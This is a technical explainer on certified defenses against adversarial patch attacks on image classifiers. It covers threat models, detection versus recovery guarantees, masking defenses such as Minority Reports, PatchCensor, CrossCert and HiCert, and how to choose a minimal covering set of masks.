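# Double-masking certification against adversarial patches for any image classifier

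## Patch attacks and what a robustness certificate promises

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial patch is a small region of the picture whose pixels an attacker has chosen to make the classifier return a wrong label. Double masking defends against such patches by blanking out rectangles of the image in two rounds, running an ordinary classifier (the base classifier) on the blanked copies, and comparing the labels. For some images, we can prove that no patch up to a stated size changes the defense's answer, and the proof holds for any base classifier. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced the method.

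### How a patch fools a classifier

Most early work on adversarial examples changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. That suits an attacker who can edit the image file, but not one who can only touch the object in front of the camera. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change go unnoticed. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the network VGG16 labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

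To make the sticker, they pasted a trial patch *p* into a training image *x* at a random location *l*, with a random rotation and scaling *t*, and then adjusted the patch's pixels by gradient descent to make the target label ŷ more probable:

p̂ = arg max over *p* of E[ log Pr( ŷ | A(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) ) ]

Here A(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) is the image with the patch pasted in, and E is the average over images, locations and transformations. Because of that average, the patch works on scenes outside its training, and an attacker can print it without knowing where it will end up. It also worked on a network that Brown and colleagues had left out of the training. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, was much less effective. They believe the patch works because a classifier has to pick the most salient item in a picture that may contain several, and the patch is more salient than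 any real object.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) examines why small patches fool image classifiers. A typical classifier computes many local features and averages them to choose a class. The part of the image that can influence a feature is called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a standard network, receptive fields measure 483 × 483 pixels, larger than the whole image, so a small patch can influence most features. Xiang and colleagues attacked 5,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a patch covering 3% of the pixels. The share of local features that pointed to a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, while the network's final answer was wrong on 99.9% of the images. Averaging accounts for much of the attack's success, because the patch produces a few very large feature values that dominate the mean.

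An attacker who designs a new patch for each image needs less space than one who wants a single sticker that works in every scene. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, cite a per-image attack that reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% with a 42 × 42 pixel square on a 299 × 299 image, about 2% of the area. But Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, note that people can share a reusable pattern and use it against every car with the same vision system. The sticker also wouldn't look out of place, because road signs often carry stickers that confuse no driver and that nobody hurries to remove, as McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) observe in *Minority Reports Defense*. Patch attacks have since spread beyond classification. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based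 Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists physical attacks on systems that locate traffic signs, vehicles and people.

### What the attacker may do

A guarantee needs a threat model, an exact statement of what the attacker can do. The standard threat model for patches allows a single square, and the defender knows only an upper limit on its size. The attacker can place the square anywhere, even over the object to be recognized, and fill it with any pixel values, choosing both separately for each image. The attacker also knows the network's weights and every detail of the defense.

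As a formula, the set of images that the attacker can produce from a clean image *x* is

A(*x*) = { **r** ⊙ *x* + (1 − **r**) ⊙ *z* : **r** ∈ R, *z* ∈ X }

The array **r** has one entry per pixel, 0 inside the patch and 1 outside, and R contains one such array for every permitted position. X is the set of all images, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacker can replace the pixels inside any one permitted square with those from any image *z*, but the rest of the original picture stays the same.

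On a 224 × 224 image, a square patch covering about 2% of the pixels measures 32 × 32 and has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. With three color channels and 256 levels per channel, the number of ways to fill the patch at each position has about 7,400 digits. Testing every possible patch is infeasible, so any guarantee has to come from a mathematical argument.

A(*x*) also includes images with a smaller or round patch that fits inside the square, because the attacker may leave some of the square's pixels unchanged. For the same reason, it includes *x* itself. It does not include images with two separate patches or a long thin strip that sticks out of the square, so a proof about A(*x*) gives no protection against them. The threat model also lets the attacker use pixel values that no printer and camera would reproduce. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still uses one contiguous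 square and the same kind of set.

### Two accuracies and two guarantees

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended classifier labels correctly. The defense can reduce this accuracy below that of the undefended network, and the loss affects users even when nobody attacks. Certified robust accuracy is the share of labelled test images *x* for which there is a proof that the defended classifier labels every image in A(*x*) correctly. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because *x* itself belongs to A(*x*), so an image that the classifier mislabels without an attack cannot have a certificate.

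What counts as a success depends on the kind of guarantee. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, set out the two in use. Write *g*(*x*) for the label that the defense returns. Certified recovery holds for an image *x* if

*g*(*x*′) = *g*(*x*) for every *x*′ in A(*x*).

If the label of the clean image is right, the defense returns the right label under every permitted attack. For certified detection the defense also has an alarm *v*, and the condition is weaker:

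if *g*(*x*′) ≠ *g*(*x*), then *v*(*x*′) = true, for every *x*′ in A(*x*).

The detection condition allows a patch to change the label if it triggers the alarm. Any image that satisfies the recovery condition also satisfies the detection condition, because no patch can change its label.

An attacker can still do damage when a defense only detects attacks. A patch that cannot get a wrong label past the defense may still trigger an alert every time, which leaves the system without a prediction to act on. That may be tolerable if a person can take over, but in the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues give the example of a fully driverless car, which has no one to do so.

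Alarms also complicate the measurement of clean accuracy. The detection-only defense of McCoyd and colleagues sometimes raises an alarm on a clean image, and a fair measure of clean accuracy has to count this as an error. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, found three papers that had not done so. For these reasons, certified figures for detection and recovery should not be compared directly, even for the same patch size and images.

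### Why a test with one attack is not enough

A defender wants to know the share of test images on which every member of A(*x*) gets the correct label. Testing with a particular attack gives an upper bound on this share, because each wrong label it produces is a real failure, but an image that withstands it might be misclassified under a better one. A certificate relies on a condition that is sufficient for safety but usually not necessary, so some images without a certificate are also safe. Certified robust accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under every permitted attack, including those not yet invented.

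Past patch defenses show how far off an experimental figure can be. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) re-examined two heuristic defenses, which rest on a plausible observation without a proof, in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. Local gradient smoothing dampens regions where neighboring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. Digital watermarking looks for dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier's error is unusually sensitive, and blanks them out. Against a standard attack with a 42 × 42 patch, ImageNet classifiers with these defenses kept 78% and 56% accuracy.

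Chiang and colleagues then adapted the attack to each defense. For gradient smoothing, they computed the attack's gradients through the smoothing step. Watermarking contains a step with no usable gradient, so they backpropagated as if that step left its input unchanged. Accuracy under the two defenses fell to 14% and 13%. It fell this far even though the attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, whereas the usual threat model allows any position.

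For a certified defense, the certificate gives a lower bound on true robustness, and an attack gives an upper bound. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, Chiang and colleagues certified 24.9% of images against a 5 × 5 patch, averaged over three models, and a standard attack left 29.1% correctly labelled. Sampling error aside, the models' true robustness lay between these two numbers, and no future attack with such a patch can reduce their accuracy below 24.9%.

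The lower bound does not cover patches larger than the assumed maximum, and it applies to test images whose true labels are known. For images that a deployed system receives, it is an estimate of how many would withstand an attack, and Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee the label of any individual image.

### Certified defenses up to early 2021

The first certified defense came from the same paper by Chiang and colleagues and used interval bounds. For a given patch position, every pixel inside the patch can take any value from 0 to 1, and every pixel outside keeps its exact value. Simple arithmetic carries these ranges through each layer of the network to give a lower and an upper bound on each class's score. If the true class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, no patch at that position can succeed. Certifying the image requires repeating this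 check for every other position. The computed ranges are generally much wider than what a patch could really cause, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow, which lowers clean accuracy. The best model for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10 reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified robust accuracy. Training that model on all patch positions would have taken almost 15 days, so Chiang and colleagues trained it on a sample of them. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

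Networks with small receptive fields did scale. If each local prediction depends on only a small part of the image, a patch can corrupt only a limited number of predictions, and the rest can outvote them. In Levine and Feizi's version, de-randomized smoothing, a network classifies the image many times, each time seeing only one vertical band of width *s*, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch of width *m* touches at most *m* + *s* − 1 bands. Each of these can move one vote from the true class to a rival, so the patch cannot overturn a lead of more than 2(*m* + *s* − 1) votes. On a 299-pixel image with 25-pixel bands, a patch 42 pixels wide touches 66 of the 299 bands, so the winner needs a lead of more than 132 votes. PatchGuard, the defense of Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, computes all its local predictions in one run of a network with 17 × 17 receptive fields. For each class,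 it discards the window of features with the strongest evidence for that class. If an attacker raises the evidence for a wrong class, the corrupted window is the one discarded, which limits what the patch can achieve. BagCert, by Metzen and Yatsura, reduces each local prediction to a 0 or a 1 per class and trains the network directly for a wide voting margin. It certified the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in roughly seven minutes.

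Xiang and colleagues later put the ImageNet results side by side, all for recovery from one square patch:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 27.8% | 22.7% | 18.0% |
| PatchGuard | 54.1–55.1% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |

Undefended classifiers of the time reached 80% to 90% on the same task. PatchGuard, the best of the three, gave up at least 25 percentage points of clean accuracy for a guarantee that covered about a quarter of the images at the 2% patch size. Better training could narrow the gap somewhat, but the small receptive field that limits the patch's influence also keeps each local prediction from using the rest of the image. Clean accuracy also caps certified accuracy, so a defense with 55% clean accuracy could not certify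 more than 55% of images. The solution was to leave the network unchanged and handle the patch in the image, so that any classifier could do the labelling, however large its receptive fields.

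## One round of masks can detect a patch but cannot recover the label (2020)

A defender who knew where the patch was could paint a gray rectangle over it and classify the rest of the image, so the attacker's pixels could not affect the answer. McCoyd and colleagues built Minority Reports on this observation. Since the defender does not know where the patch is, their defense places the rectangle at each position in turn.

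### Sliding a mask over the image

A mask is a rectangle of pixels set to a fixed value to hide that part of the image from the classifier. Against a 5 × 5 patch, McCoyd and colleagues move a 7 × 7 mask across the image one pixel at a time. On a 28 × 28 picture of a handwritten digit, the mask has 22 × 22 positions, which gives 484 masked copies. The base classifier labels each copy in a separate run, called an inference pass, and each label is a one-mask prediction. The defense arranges the predictions in a 22 × 22 grid.

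Because the mask is two pixels wider than the patch, there is always a 3 × 3 block of neighboring mask positions that each hide the patch completely. The nine predictions in that block match those for the clean image. On an attacked image, most predictions in the grid are typically the attacker's label, while a small cluster has a different one. In the simplest version of the defense, each 3 × 3 block votes for a label if its nine predictions agree and otherwise abstains. The defense returns a label if all the votes go to it and raises an alarm if two labels receive votes.

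The blocks are meant to prevent false alarms. On a clean image, a gray square over an important detail can easily cause one wrong prediction, but nine neighboring predictions seldom agree on the same wrong label. The full version drops the lowest of the nine confidence scores, averages the rest, and counts a vote if the average reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes more blocks abstain, which reduces false alarms but also certifies fewer images, since an image is certified only if every block votes for the right label.

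On CIFAR-10 with a 5 × 5 patch, one threshold gave 92.4% clean accuracy and 43.8% certified robust accuracy, and another gave 78.8% and 77.6%. Clean accuracy here counts a false alarm as an error. McCoyd and colleagues found the defense extremely ineffective unless they trained the base classifier on images with randomly placed squares blanked out. This training lowered accuracy on unmasked images by at most 0.3 percentage points.

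### Why correct one-mask predictions guarantee detection

The proof works for any covering mask set M, not only the 3 × 3 blocks. A mask set is covering if every allowed patch position lies wholly inside at least one of its masks. The defense computes the base classifier's prediction *f*(*x*ₘ) for every mask *m* in M, where *x*ₘ is the image *x* with *m* applied. It returns the label if all the predictions agree and raises an alarm otherwise.

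**Claim.** Suppose a clean image *x* with true label *y* satisfies *f*(*x*ₘ) = *y* for every *m* in M. Then, for every attacked image *x*′ in A(*x*), the defense either returns *y* or raises an alarm.

**Proof.** The images *x* and *x*′ differ only inside one patch position, and some mask *k* in M covers that position. With *k* applied, the two images are identical, so *f*(*x*′ₖ) = *f*(*xₖ*) = *y*. The attacker may control all the other one-mask predictions on *x*′. If they all equal *y*, the defense returns *y*. If any of them differs from *y*, it disagrees with the prediction under *k*, and the defense raises an alarm. ∎

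The proof uses only the fact that *f* gives identical images the same label. The classifier's architecture and training affect how many images satisfy the condition, but not whether the guarantee holds. To check the condition, the defender runs the classifier once per mask on a clean, labelled image, without simulating an attack. Later masking detectors use the same basic test. In the 2026 MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues still describe detection as raising an alarm when the prediction on any copy with one mask differs from the prediction on the unmasked image.

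The rule also makes it easy for an attacker to force an alarm every time. The attacker only needs to change one of the one-mask predictions, and a patch that fools the classifier will usually change many, because most masks don't cover it.

### Two clean images, one attacked image

When a certified image triggers the alarm, the right label is among the one-mask predictions because at least one mask hides the patch. Choosing the label of the smallest cluster of predictions is unsafe because the attacker can design a patch that produces several small clusters with different labels. In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues call it challenging to tell the prediction unaffected by the patch from the manipulated ones. A short argument, not from their paper, shows that no rule can do so for every base classifier.

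A hypothetical signal has two lamps, so far apart that no single mask touches both. In picture *a*, both lamps are red and the label is "stop". Picture *b* is identical except that both lamps are green and the label is "go". A classifier can label both pictures correctly under any one mask, because at least one lamp stays visible. One attacker pastes a green lamp over the left lamp in *a*, and another pastes a red lamp over the right lamp in *b*. Both end up with the same picture, green on the left and red on the right. Any label a defense returns for it is wrong for at least one of the two originals.

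Let P and Q be two patch positions. Let *a* and *b* be clean images with different labels, *y* and *z* respectively, that differ only inside P and Q, and suppose that no single mask hides all the pixels where they differ. Let *c* be the image that equals *b* inside P and *a* everywhere else.

- The images *c* and *a* differ only inside P, so *c* belongs to A(*a*).
- Inside P, *c* equals *b*. Outside P, *c* equals *a*, which differs from *b* only inside Q. So *c* belongs to A(*b*).

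No defense *g* can certifiably recover the correct label of both images, no matter how many inference passes it makes, because it would need both *g*(*c*) = *y* and *g*(*c*) = *z*.

We still have to check that *a* and *b* can both have correct one-mask predictions. Under any given mask, at least one pixel where they differ remains visible, so the two masked copies are different. We also assume that neither image contains the mask's fill value, so copies made with different masks have different blank areas and cannot be equal. A classifier can therefore assign *y* to every masked copy of *a* and *z* to every masked copy of *b*. This means that correct one-mask predictions are enough for certified detection but not for certified recovery.

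The argument concerns what can be proved for every classifier, not how many real photographs have such a partner. It holds regardless of how many masks cover each position, which matters for CertMask, a 2025 method that covers each position several times in a single round. It does depend on mask size. If every pair of patch positions fits inside some mask, the images *a* and *b* look the same under that mask and cannot both have correct one-mask predictions. De-randomized smoothing uses masks this large, leaving visible only a narrow band that misses the patch in most copies.

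With smaller masks, a stronger condition on the clean image removes the conflict. An image has two-mask correctness if the base classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks from the covering set, including pairs that use the same mask twice. The images *a* and *b* differ only within P and Q, so applying a mask that covers P and a mask that covers Q makes them identical. In the example, hiding both lamps removes everything that distinguishes "stop" from "go". Two-mask correctness would require the classifier to label this masked image *y* for *a* and *z* for *b*. The classifier returns only one label, so at most one of the two images can satisfy the condition.

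The same reasoning applies to any two clean images that an attacker can turn into the same attacked image, since they can differ only inside two patch positions. If both have two-mask correctness, they must have the same label. In principle, the attacked image is then enough to recover the correct label, and PatchCleanser's double masking does so with a second round of masks.

### How much more detection certifies

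A classifier that is correct under every pair of masks is also correct under every single mask, so with the same classifier and masks, recovery cannot certify more images than the simple detection rule. Xiang and colleagues compared the two guarantees on ImageNet with a 2% patch. Detection certified up to 74.3% of images, but when clean accuracy was near 84%, each guarantee covered only about 60%.

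The advantage probably disappears because of false alarms. A detector that reacts to every disagreement certifies many images but also raises alarms on many clean ones. Ignoring some disagreements raises clean accuracy but loses the certificates that depended on them. Minority Reports shows the same tradeoff on CIFAR-10, where gaining 13.6 points of clean accuracy lowers certified accuracy by 33.8 points. For a system that has to answer on nearly all clean images, detection may have no advantage over recovery.

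### PatchCensor: hiding blocks inside a transformer

Minority Reports was too slow for large images. With a mask stride (the distance between neighboring mask positions) of one pixel, a 34 × 34 mask on a 224 × 224 image requires 191 × 191 = 36,481 inference passes. CrossCert cites an estimate that the ImageNet evaluation would take almost a month.

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) reduced the number of passes by using the structure of the vision transformer, which divides a picture into blocks and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. Here the blocks are 16 × 16 pixels each and form a 14 × 14 grid. PatchCensor hides a square of blocks by preventing the rest of the network from attending to them. A 32 × 32 pixel patch can touch at most 3 × 3 blocks, and a square of that size has 12 × 12 positions in the grid, so 144 masked passes cover every possible patch.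 PatchCensor returns the unmasked prediction and raises an alarm if any masked prediction differs from it.

With a pretrained transformer and no further training, PatchCensor certified 67.2% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Fine-tuning on images with missing blocks raised this to 69.4%. Clean accuracy was 81.8% before fine-tuning and 82.7% after, but these figures are for the base classifier and do not count false alarms as errors. Against a patch covering a quarter of the image, the fine-tuned model still certified 45.6%.

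Huang and colleagues prefer detection because a patch may cover the object that the classifier has to recognize, and then nothing may be left from which to recover the label. A driver-assistance system that detects the patch can still warn the driver. They also tested small objects by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 × 32 to 20 × 20 pixels, padding them back to full size and retraining the models. PatchCensor's certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6%. Two recovery defenses lost more, with PatchGuard falling from 53.2% to 10.8% and de-randomized smoothing from 51.9% to 1.0%. But both rely on small receptive fields, so the experiment is not evidence against recovery in general.

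Traffic signs were harder to certify than ImageNet images. On a German dataset of sign photographs, the transformer reached 97.4% clean accuracy without fine-tuning, but PatchCensor certified only 40.9% of the images against a 2% patch. Fine-tuning raised the certified share to 70.3%. Huang and colleagues suggest signs are harder because they fill most of the picture, so a mask is more likely to hide something essential.

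### CrossCert: a right label without an alarm

CrossCert addresses the forced alarm. It runs two recovery defenses on each image, a slightly modified form of double masking and a voting defense like de-randomized smoothing. It returns the label from double masking, and raises an alarm if the two defenses give different labels or if double masking falls back on its default answer, the majority label.

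Suppose both defenses give a clean image the same label and at least one has a recovery certificate for it. An attacker may fool the other, but the two labels will then differ and the alarm will sound. CrossCert can also certify some images for which neither defense has a certificate. For every patch position, it lists the wrong labels an attacker might get from each defense. If the two lists for a position never share a label, no patch can make both defenses give the same wrong label, and the alarm will sound whenever their labels differ.

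When both defenses certify the image and agree on its label, the guarantee is stronger, because every attacked version receives that label and none raises an alarm. Zhou and colleagues call this property unwavering certification. Formally, *g*(*x*′) = *g*(*x*) and *v*(*x*′) = false for every *x*′ in A(*x*). An ordinary recovery defense also raises no alarm on its certified images, but only because it has no alarm, so it gives no warning when an attack on another image succeeds.

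On ImageNet with a 2% patch, CrossCert certified detection for 63.2% of the images, recovery for 57.8% and the unwavering property for 39.5%. In the same tests, PatchCensor certified detection for 66.2%. ViP, a detector that uses the same rule with a transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of pictures, reached 74.0%. CrossCert certifies detection for fewer images and has to run two recovery defenses, but for about two images in five it also guarantees that an attack will not trigger an alert.

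### HiCert: certificates for images with wrong one-mask predictions

All detectors based on one-mask agreement fail on a clean image if even one mask causes a wrong prediction. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows a 50 km/h speed-limit sign that the classifier reads correctly, but it reads some of the masked copies as 100 km/h. An attacker can alter this image so that all predictions agree on a wrong label and the detector raises no alarm.

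HiCert also takes the classifier's confidence into account. It raises an alarm if any one-mask prediction differs from the unmasked prediction or has confidence below a threshold τ. A clean image gets a certificate if every wrong one-mask prediction on it has confidence below τ. This guarantees an alarm when a patch makes the unmasked prediction wrong, because a mask that covers the patch produces the same masked image as it would from the clean image. If the prediction on that masked image is right, it differs from the unmasked prediction, and if it is wrong, its confidence is below τ, so the alarm is triggered in both cases.

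HiCert requires an alarm for every attacked image that receives a wrong label. PatchCensor and ViP require one only when the label differs from the prediction on the clean image. The two definitions are equivalent when the clean prediction is correct. But if the classifier already mistakes a cliff warning for a no-limit sign, the weaker definition permits a patch that keeps the mistake and suppresses an alarm that the clean image would have triggered. One-mask agreement offers almost no protection in such cases, because only one of 8,751 ImageNet images that the base classifier mislabelled had correct predictions under every mask.

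Zhou and colleagues compared HiCert with one-mask agreement and with PatchGuard++, an earlier detector that ignores disagreements whose confidence is below a threshold. All three used the same 36 masks and base classifier, which labels 82.5% of ImageNet images correctly without a defense. The table gives shares of all images for a 2% patch. The last two columns follow from Zhou and colleagues' breakdown of the clean images.

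| Detection rule | Right label and certified | Right label, no alarm on the clean image | Right label, but a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | 61.4% | 77.9% | 4.6% |
| One-mask agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 13.2% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 21.1% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 40.1% |

The third column is clean accuracy with false alarms counted as errors. By that measure, HiCert at threshold 0.8 is correct on fewer than half of the clean images, and much of its certified accuracy comes from images that set off the alarm even without a patch. At a threshold of 1, it would raise an alarm on everything and certify everything. The stricter rule does make unflagged labels more reliable. On clean images that raise no alarm, HiCert at threshold 0.8 is right 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for one-mask agreement. That may justify the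 false alarms at a checkpoint where staff can inspect every flagged item.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked the detectors. With a 2% patch on ImageNet, their attack evaded one-mask agreement on almost all the images that the rule could not certify, so the rule's certified figure is close to its true robustness. HiCert also fails to certify some images, even at a threshold of 0.9. Some of these show two objects of different classes, and covering one makes the classifier predict the other's class with high confidence. In the rest, the mask changes what the single object appears to be.

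## Choosing masks that cover every patch position (2021)

Detection and recovery by masking both need a set of masks in which at least one covers the patch wherever it is placed, and each mask adds inference passes. PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, showed how to cover a 224 × 224 image with 36 masks, whereas Minority Reports used 484 on a 28 × 28 digit image.

They write a mask **m** as an array like the patch array **r**, with 0 at the pixels it hides and 1 elsewhere. A mask set M is covering for a set R of patch positions if

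for every **r** in R there is an **m** in M such that **m**[*i*, *j*] ≤ **r**[*i*, *j*] at every pixel (*i*, *j*).

The inequality means that the mask array is 0 wherever the patch array is 0, so the mask hides the entire patch. A single mask must do this, because if a patch lies half under one mask and half under another, each masked copy still shows some of the attacker's pixels and is not guaranteed to match the corresponding copy of the clean image.

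The condition is purely geometric, so the defender can check it once, in advance, without the image or the classifier. Later masking defenses kept this condition. In the MRCert paper of October 2026, Zhou and colleagues still require each permitted patch to fit entirely inside at least one mask.

### One row of pixels

Take a row of *n* pixels numbered from 0, a patch of width *p* and a mask of width *m*. A patch that starts at pixel *a* ends at *a* + *p* − 1, and a mask that starts at pixel *i* ends at *i* + *m* − 1. The mask hides the patch exactly when

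*i* ≤ *a* ≤ *i* + *m* − *p*.

So each mask handles *m* − *p* + 1 consecutive starting positions of the patch. If the mask stride is *s*, the next mask takes over at *a* = *i* + *s*. There is no gap between the two if *i* + *s* is at most *i* + *m* − *p* + 1, which gives the rule

*m* ≥ *p* + *s* − 1.

If the masks are one pixel too narrow, a patch starting at *i* + *s* − 1 extends one pixel past the right edge of the first mask and one pixel past the left edge of the second. At the smallest permitted width, neighboring masks overlap by *p* − 1 pixels, where *p* is the patch width.

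Xiang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a row of six pixels and a patch two pixels wide. Masks two pixels wide need a stride of 1 and five positions. Masks three pixels wide allow a stride of 2 and need three positions (0, 2 and 3). A mask at position 4 would run off the row, so the last mask moves back to position 3, flush with the edge.

The voting scheme of Minority Reports added redundancy by using more masks than the rule requires. For a 7-pixel mask and a 5-pixel patch, the rule permits a stride of 3, so 8 × 8 = 64 masks would cover every patch position on the digit.

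### From a budget to a mask size

A defender usually starts with a limit on computation, expressed as a budget of *k* masks per axis. The patch has *n* − *p* + 1 possible starting positions in the row, and a mask of width *p* + *s* − 1 handles *s* of them. For *k* masks to handle them all, *s* must be at least (*n* − *p* + 1)/*k*. Rounding up to a whole pixel gives

*s* = ⌈(*n* − *p* + 1) / *k*⌉ and *m* = *p* + *s* − 1.

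The masks start at 0, *s*, 2*s* and so on for as long as they fit in the row, and a final mask starts at *n* − *m* if the regular steps do not already end there. Their number is

⌈(*n* − *m*) / *s*⌉ + 1 = ⌈(*n* − *p* + 1) / *s*⌉.

The number of masks needed is never more than the budget *k*, but rounding can make it smaller. For example, with *n* = 224, *p* = 32 and *k* = 16, the stride is 13 and 15 masks are enough.

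For a two-dimensional image, the defender applies the formulas to each axis separately and places a mask at every combination of the resulting horizontal and vertical positions. A rectangular mask covers a rectangular patch exactly when it covers the patch along both axes. For any patch, at least one horizontal position covers its width and at least one vertical position covers its height, and the set includes the mask that combines them. The image size, patch size and budget can differ between the axes. With budgets of *k*₀ and *k*₁, the set has up to *k*₀ × *k*₁ masks.

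### The standard case: 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels

Most of the PatchCleanser experiments on ImageNet use 224 × 224 images and six masks per axis. For a 32 × 32 patch, which covers 2% of the image, there are 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 starting positions per axis. The stride is 193 / 6 ≈ 32.17, rounded up to 33, and the mask side is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. Masks start every 33 pixels from 0 to 132. A mask starting at 165 would extend past the edge, so the final mask starts at 224 − 64 = 160.

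| Mask starts at | Pixels it hides | Patches it hides start at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–63 | 0–32 |
| 33 | 33–96 | 33–65 |
| 66 | 66–129 | 66–98 |
| 99 | 99–162 | 99–131 |
| 132 | 132–195 | 132–164 |
| 160 | 160–223 | 160–192 |

The last column contains every number from 0 to 192, so the six positions cover the axis. Using them on both axes gives 36 masks, which together cover all 37,249 patch positions. One mask hides 4,096 of the 50,176 pixels, or 8.2% of the image. Two masks that do not overlap hide 16.3%, so certification requires the base classifier to recognize the object with up to that much of the image missing.

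The block vote in Minority Reports relies on a 3 × 3 block of mask positions that all hide the patch. This works in the middle of an image but can fail at its edge. In a note accompanying the PatchCleanser code, the Princeton INSPIRE Research Group showed that no such block exists for a patch in the corner, because only the mask in the same corner covers the patch's corner pixel. The same problem affects any patch less than two pixels from an edge, so the block vote's certificates are unsound for those positions. Simple one-mask agreement is unaffected because it needs only one mask over the patch.

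Starting the masks two pixels outside the image corrects the error. Much of block voting's apparent benefit in the group's ImageNet experiments came from that error, since block voting improved the results significantly with the flawed masks but made only a slight difference with the corrected ones.

### Why no smaller set of masks will do

The grid uses the fewest masks possible for its mask size. The PatchCleanser paper does not prove this, but a short argument does.

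**Claim.** Let *K* = ⌈(*n* − *p* + 1)/*s*⌉ and *m* = *p* + *s* − 1. Any set of *m* × *m* masks that covers every *p* × *p* patch position in an *n* × *n* image contains at least *K*² masks.

**Proof.** Consider the patches whose top left corners are at (*is*, *js*), where *i* and *j* run from 0 to *K* − 1. By the definition of *K*, (*K* − 1)*s* is less than *n* − *p* + 1, so all *K*² patches fit inside the image. Any two of them start at least *s* pixels apart on at least one axis. A mask that hid both would have to be at least *s* + *p* pixels long on that axis, one more than *m*. So no mask hides two of these patches, and each needs a mask of its own. The grid has exactly *K*² masks, so no covering set is smaller. ∎

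In the standard case, the patches start at 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 165 on each axis, and the last ends at pixel 196, well inside the image. A 64-pixel-wide mask cannot cover two neighbors, which together span 33 + 32 = 65 pixels, so these 36 patches need 36 different masks. Likewise, in the six-pixel row, patches starting at 0, 2 and 4 need three masks because a three-pixel mask cannot contain two of them.

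Thirty-six smaller square masks cannot cover every patch position either. With a side of 63 pixels, the stride can be at most 32, and the same argument then requires 7 × 7 = 49 masks. One of the example commands released with the PatchCleanser code sets the stride to 32 for a 32-pixel patch and produces this set. The last two masks on each axis start at 160 and 161, so the defender uses 13 extra masks to make every mask just one pixel narrower. Specifying the mask budget instead of the stride avoids these extra masks.

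The bound applies to masks that are at most 64 pixels long on both axes. Oblong masks can cover every position with slightly fewer masks. For example, 35 masks of 70 × 59 pixels are enough, but each hides 4,130 pixels, compared with 4,096 for a 64 × 64 mask.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives a weaker lower bound for two dimensions by comparing areas. It divides the total area of possible patch centers by the largest area one mask can handle, and proves that a grid needs at most twice the resulting number of masks. For pixel positions in the standard case, this reasoning gives 37,249 / 33² ≈ 34.2, or at least 35 masks. The spaced patches raise this bound to 36, and the same idea shows that the *CertMask* grid is exactly optimal when each patch needs only one mask.

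The formulas also allow the patch to be centered anywhere in the image, even if part of it would extend past the edge. In the standard case, this gives 224 / (64 − 32) = 7 masks per axis, one more than necessary.

### Few large masks or many small ones

A smaller budget means a larger stride, which requires larger masks to cover every patch position. The table applies the formulas to a 224 × 224 image. The first five rows use a 32-pixel patch, and the last two use a 39-pixel patch, which covers about 3% of the image.

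| Patch side | Budget per axis | Stride | Mask side | Masks | Hidden by one mask | Most hidden by two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 97 | 128 | 4 | 32.7% | 63.3% |
| 32 | 3 | 65 | 96 | 9 | 18.4% | 36.7% |
| 32 | 6 | 33 | 64 | 36 | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| 32 | 12 | 17 | 48 | 144 | 4.6% | 9.2% |
| 32 | 193 | 1 | 32 | 37,249 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 39 | 3 | 62 | 100 | 9 | 19.9% | 39.9% |
| 39 | 6 | 31 | 69 | 36 | 9.5% | 19.0% |

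With three masks per axis, each square mask must be 100 pixels wide to guard against the 39-pixel patch, and two masks can hide almost 40% of the image. With six per axis, the masks are only 69 pixels wide, and two hide at most 19%. A classifier is more likely to make a mistake when less of the object is visible, so the larger set should certify more images, but it requires running the classifier with four times as many masks.

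The gain from extra masks shrinks quickly. For the 32-pixel patch, going from three to six masks per axis shortens the mask side by 32 pixels, and going from six to twelve shortens it by only 16, although the total number of masks quadruples each time. However many masks are used, they can't be smaller than the patch. In the experiments of Xiang and colleagues, certified robust accuracy rises steeply at first as masks are added and then levels off, and they chose six per axis.

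PatchCensor, the transformer-based detector, uses the same number and size of masks as the fourth row. Its stride is 16 instead of 17, to match the transformer's blocks, so by the covering rule its masks can cover patches up to 48 − 16 + 1 = 33 pixels wide.

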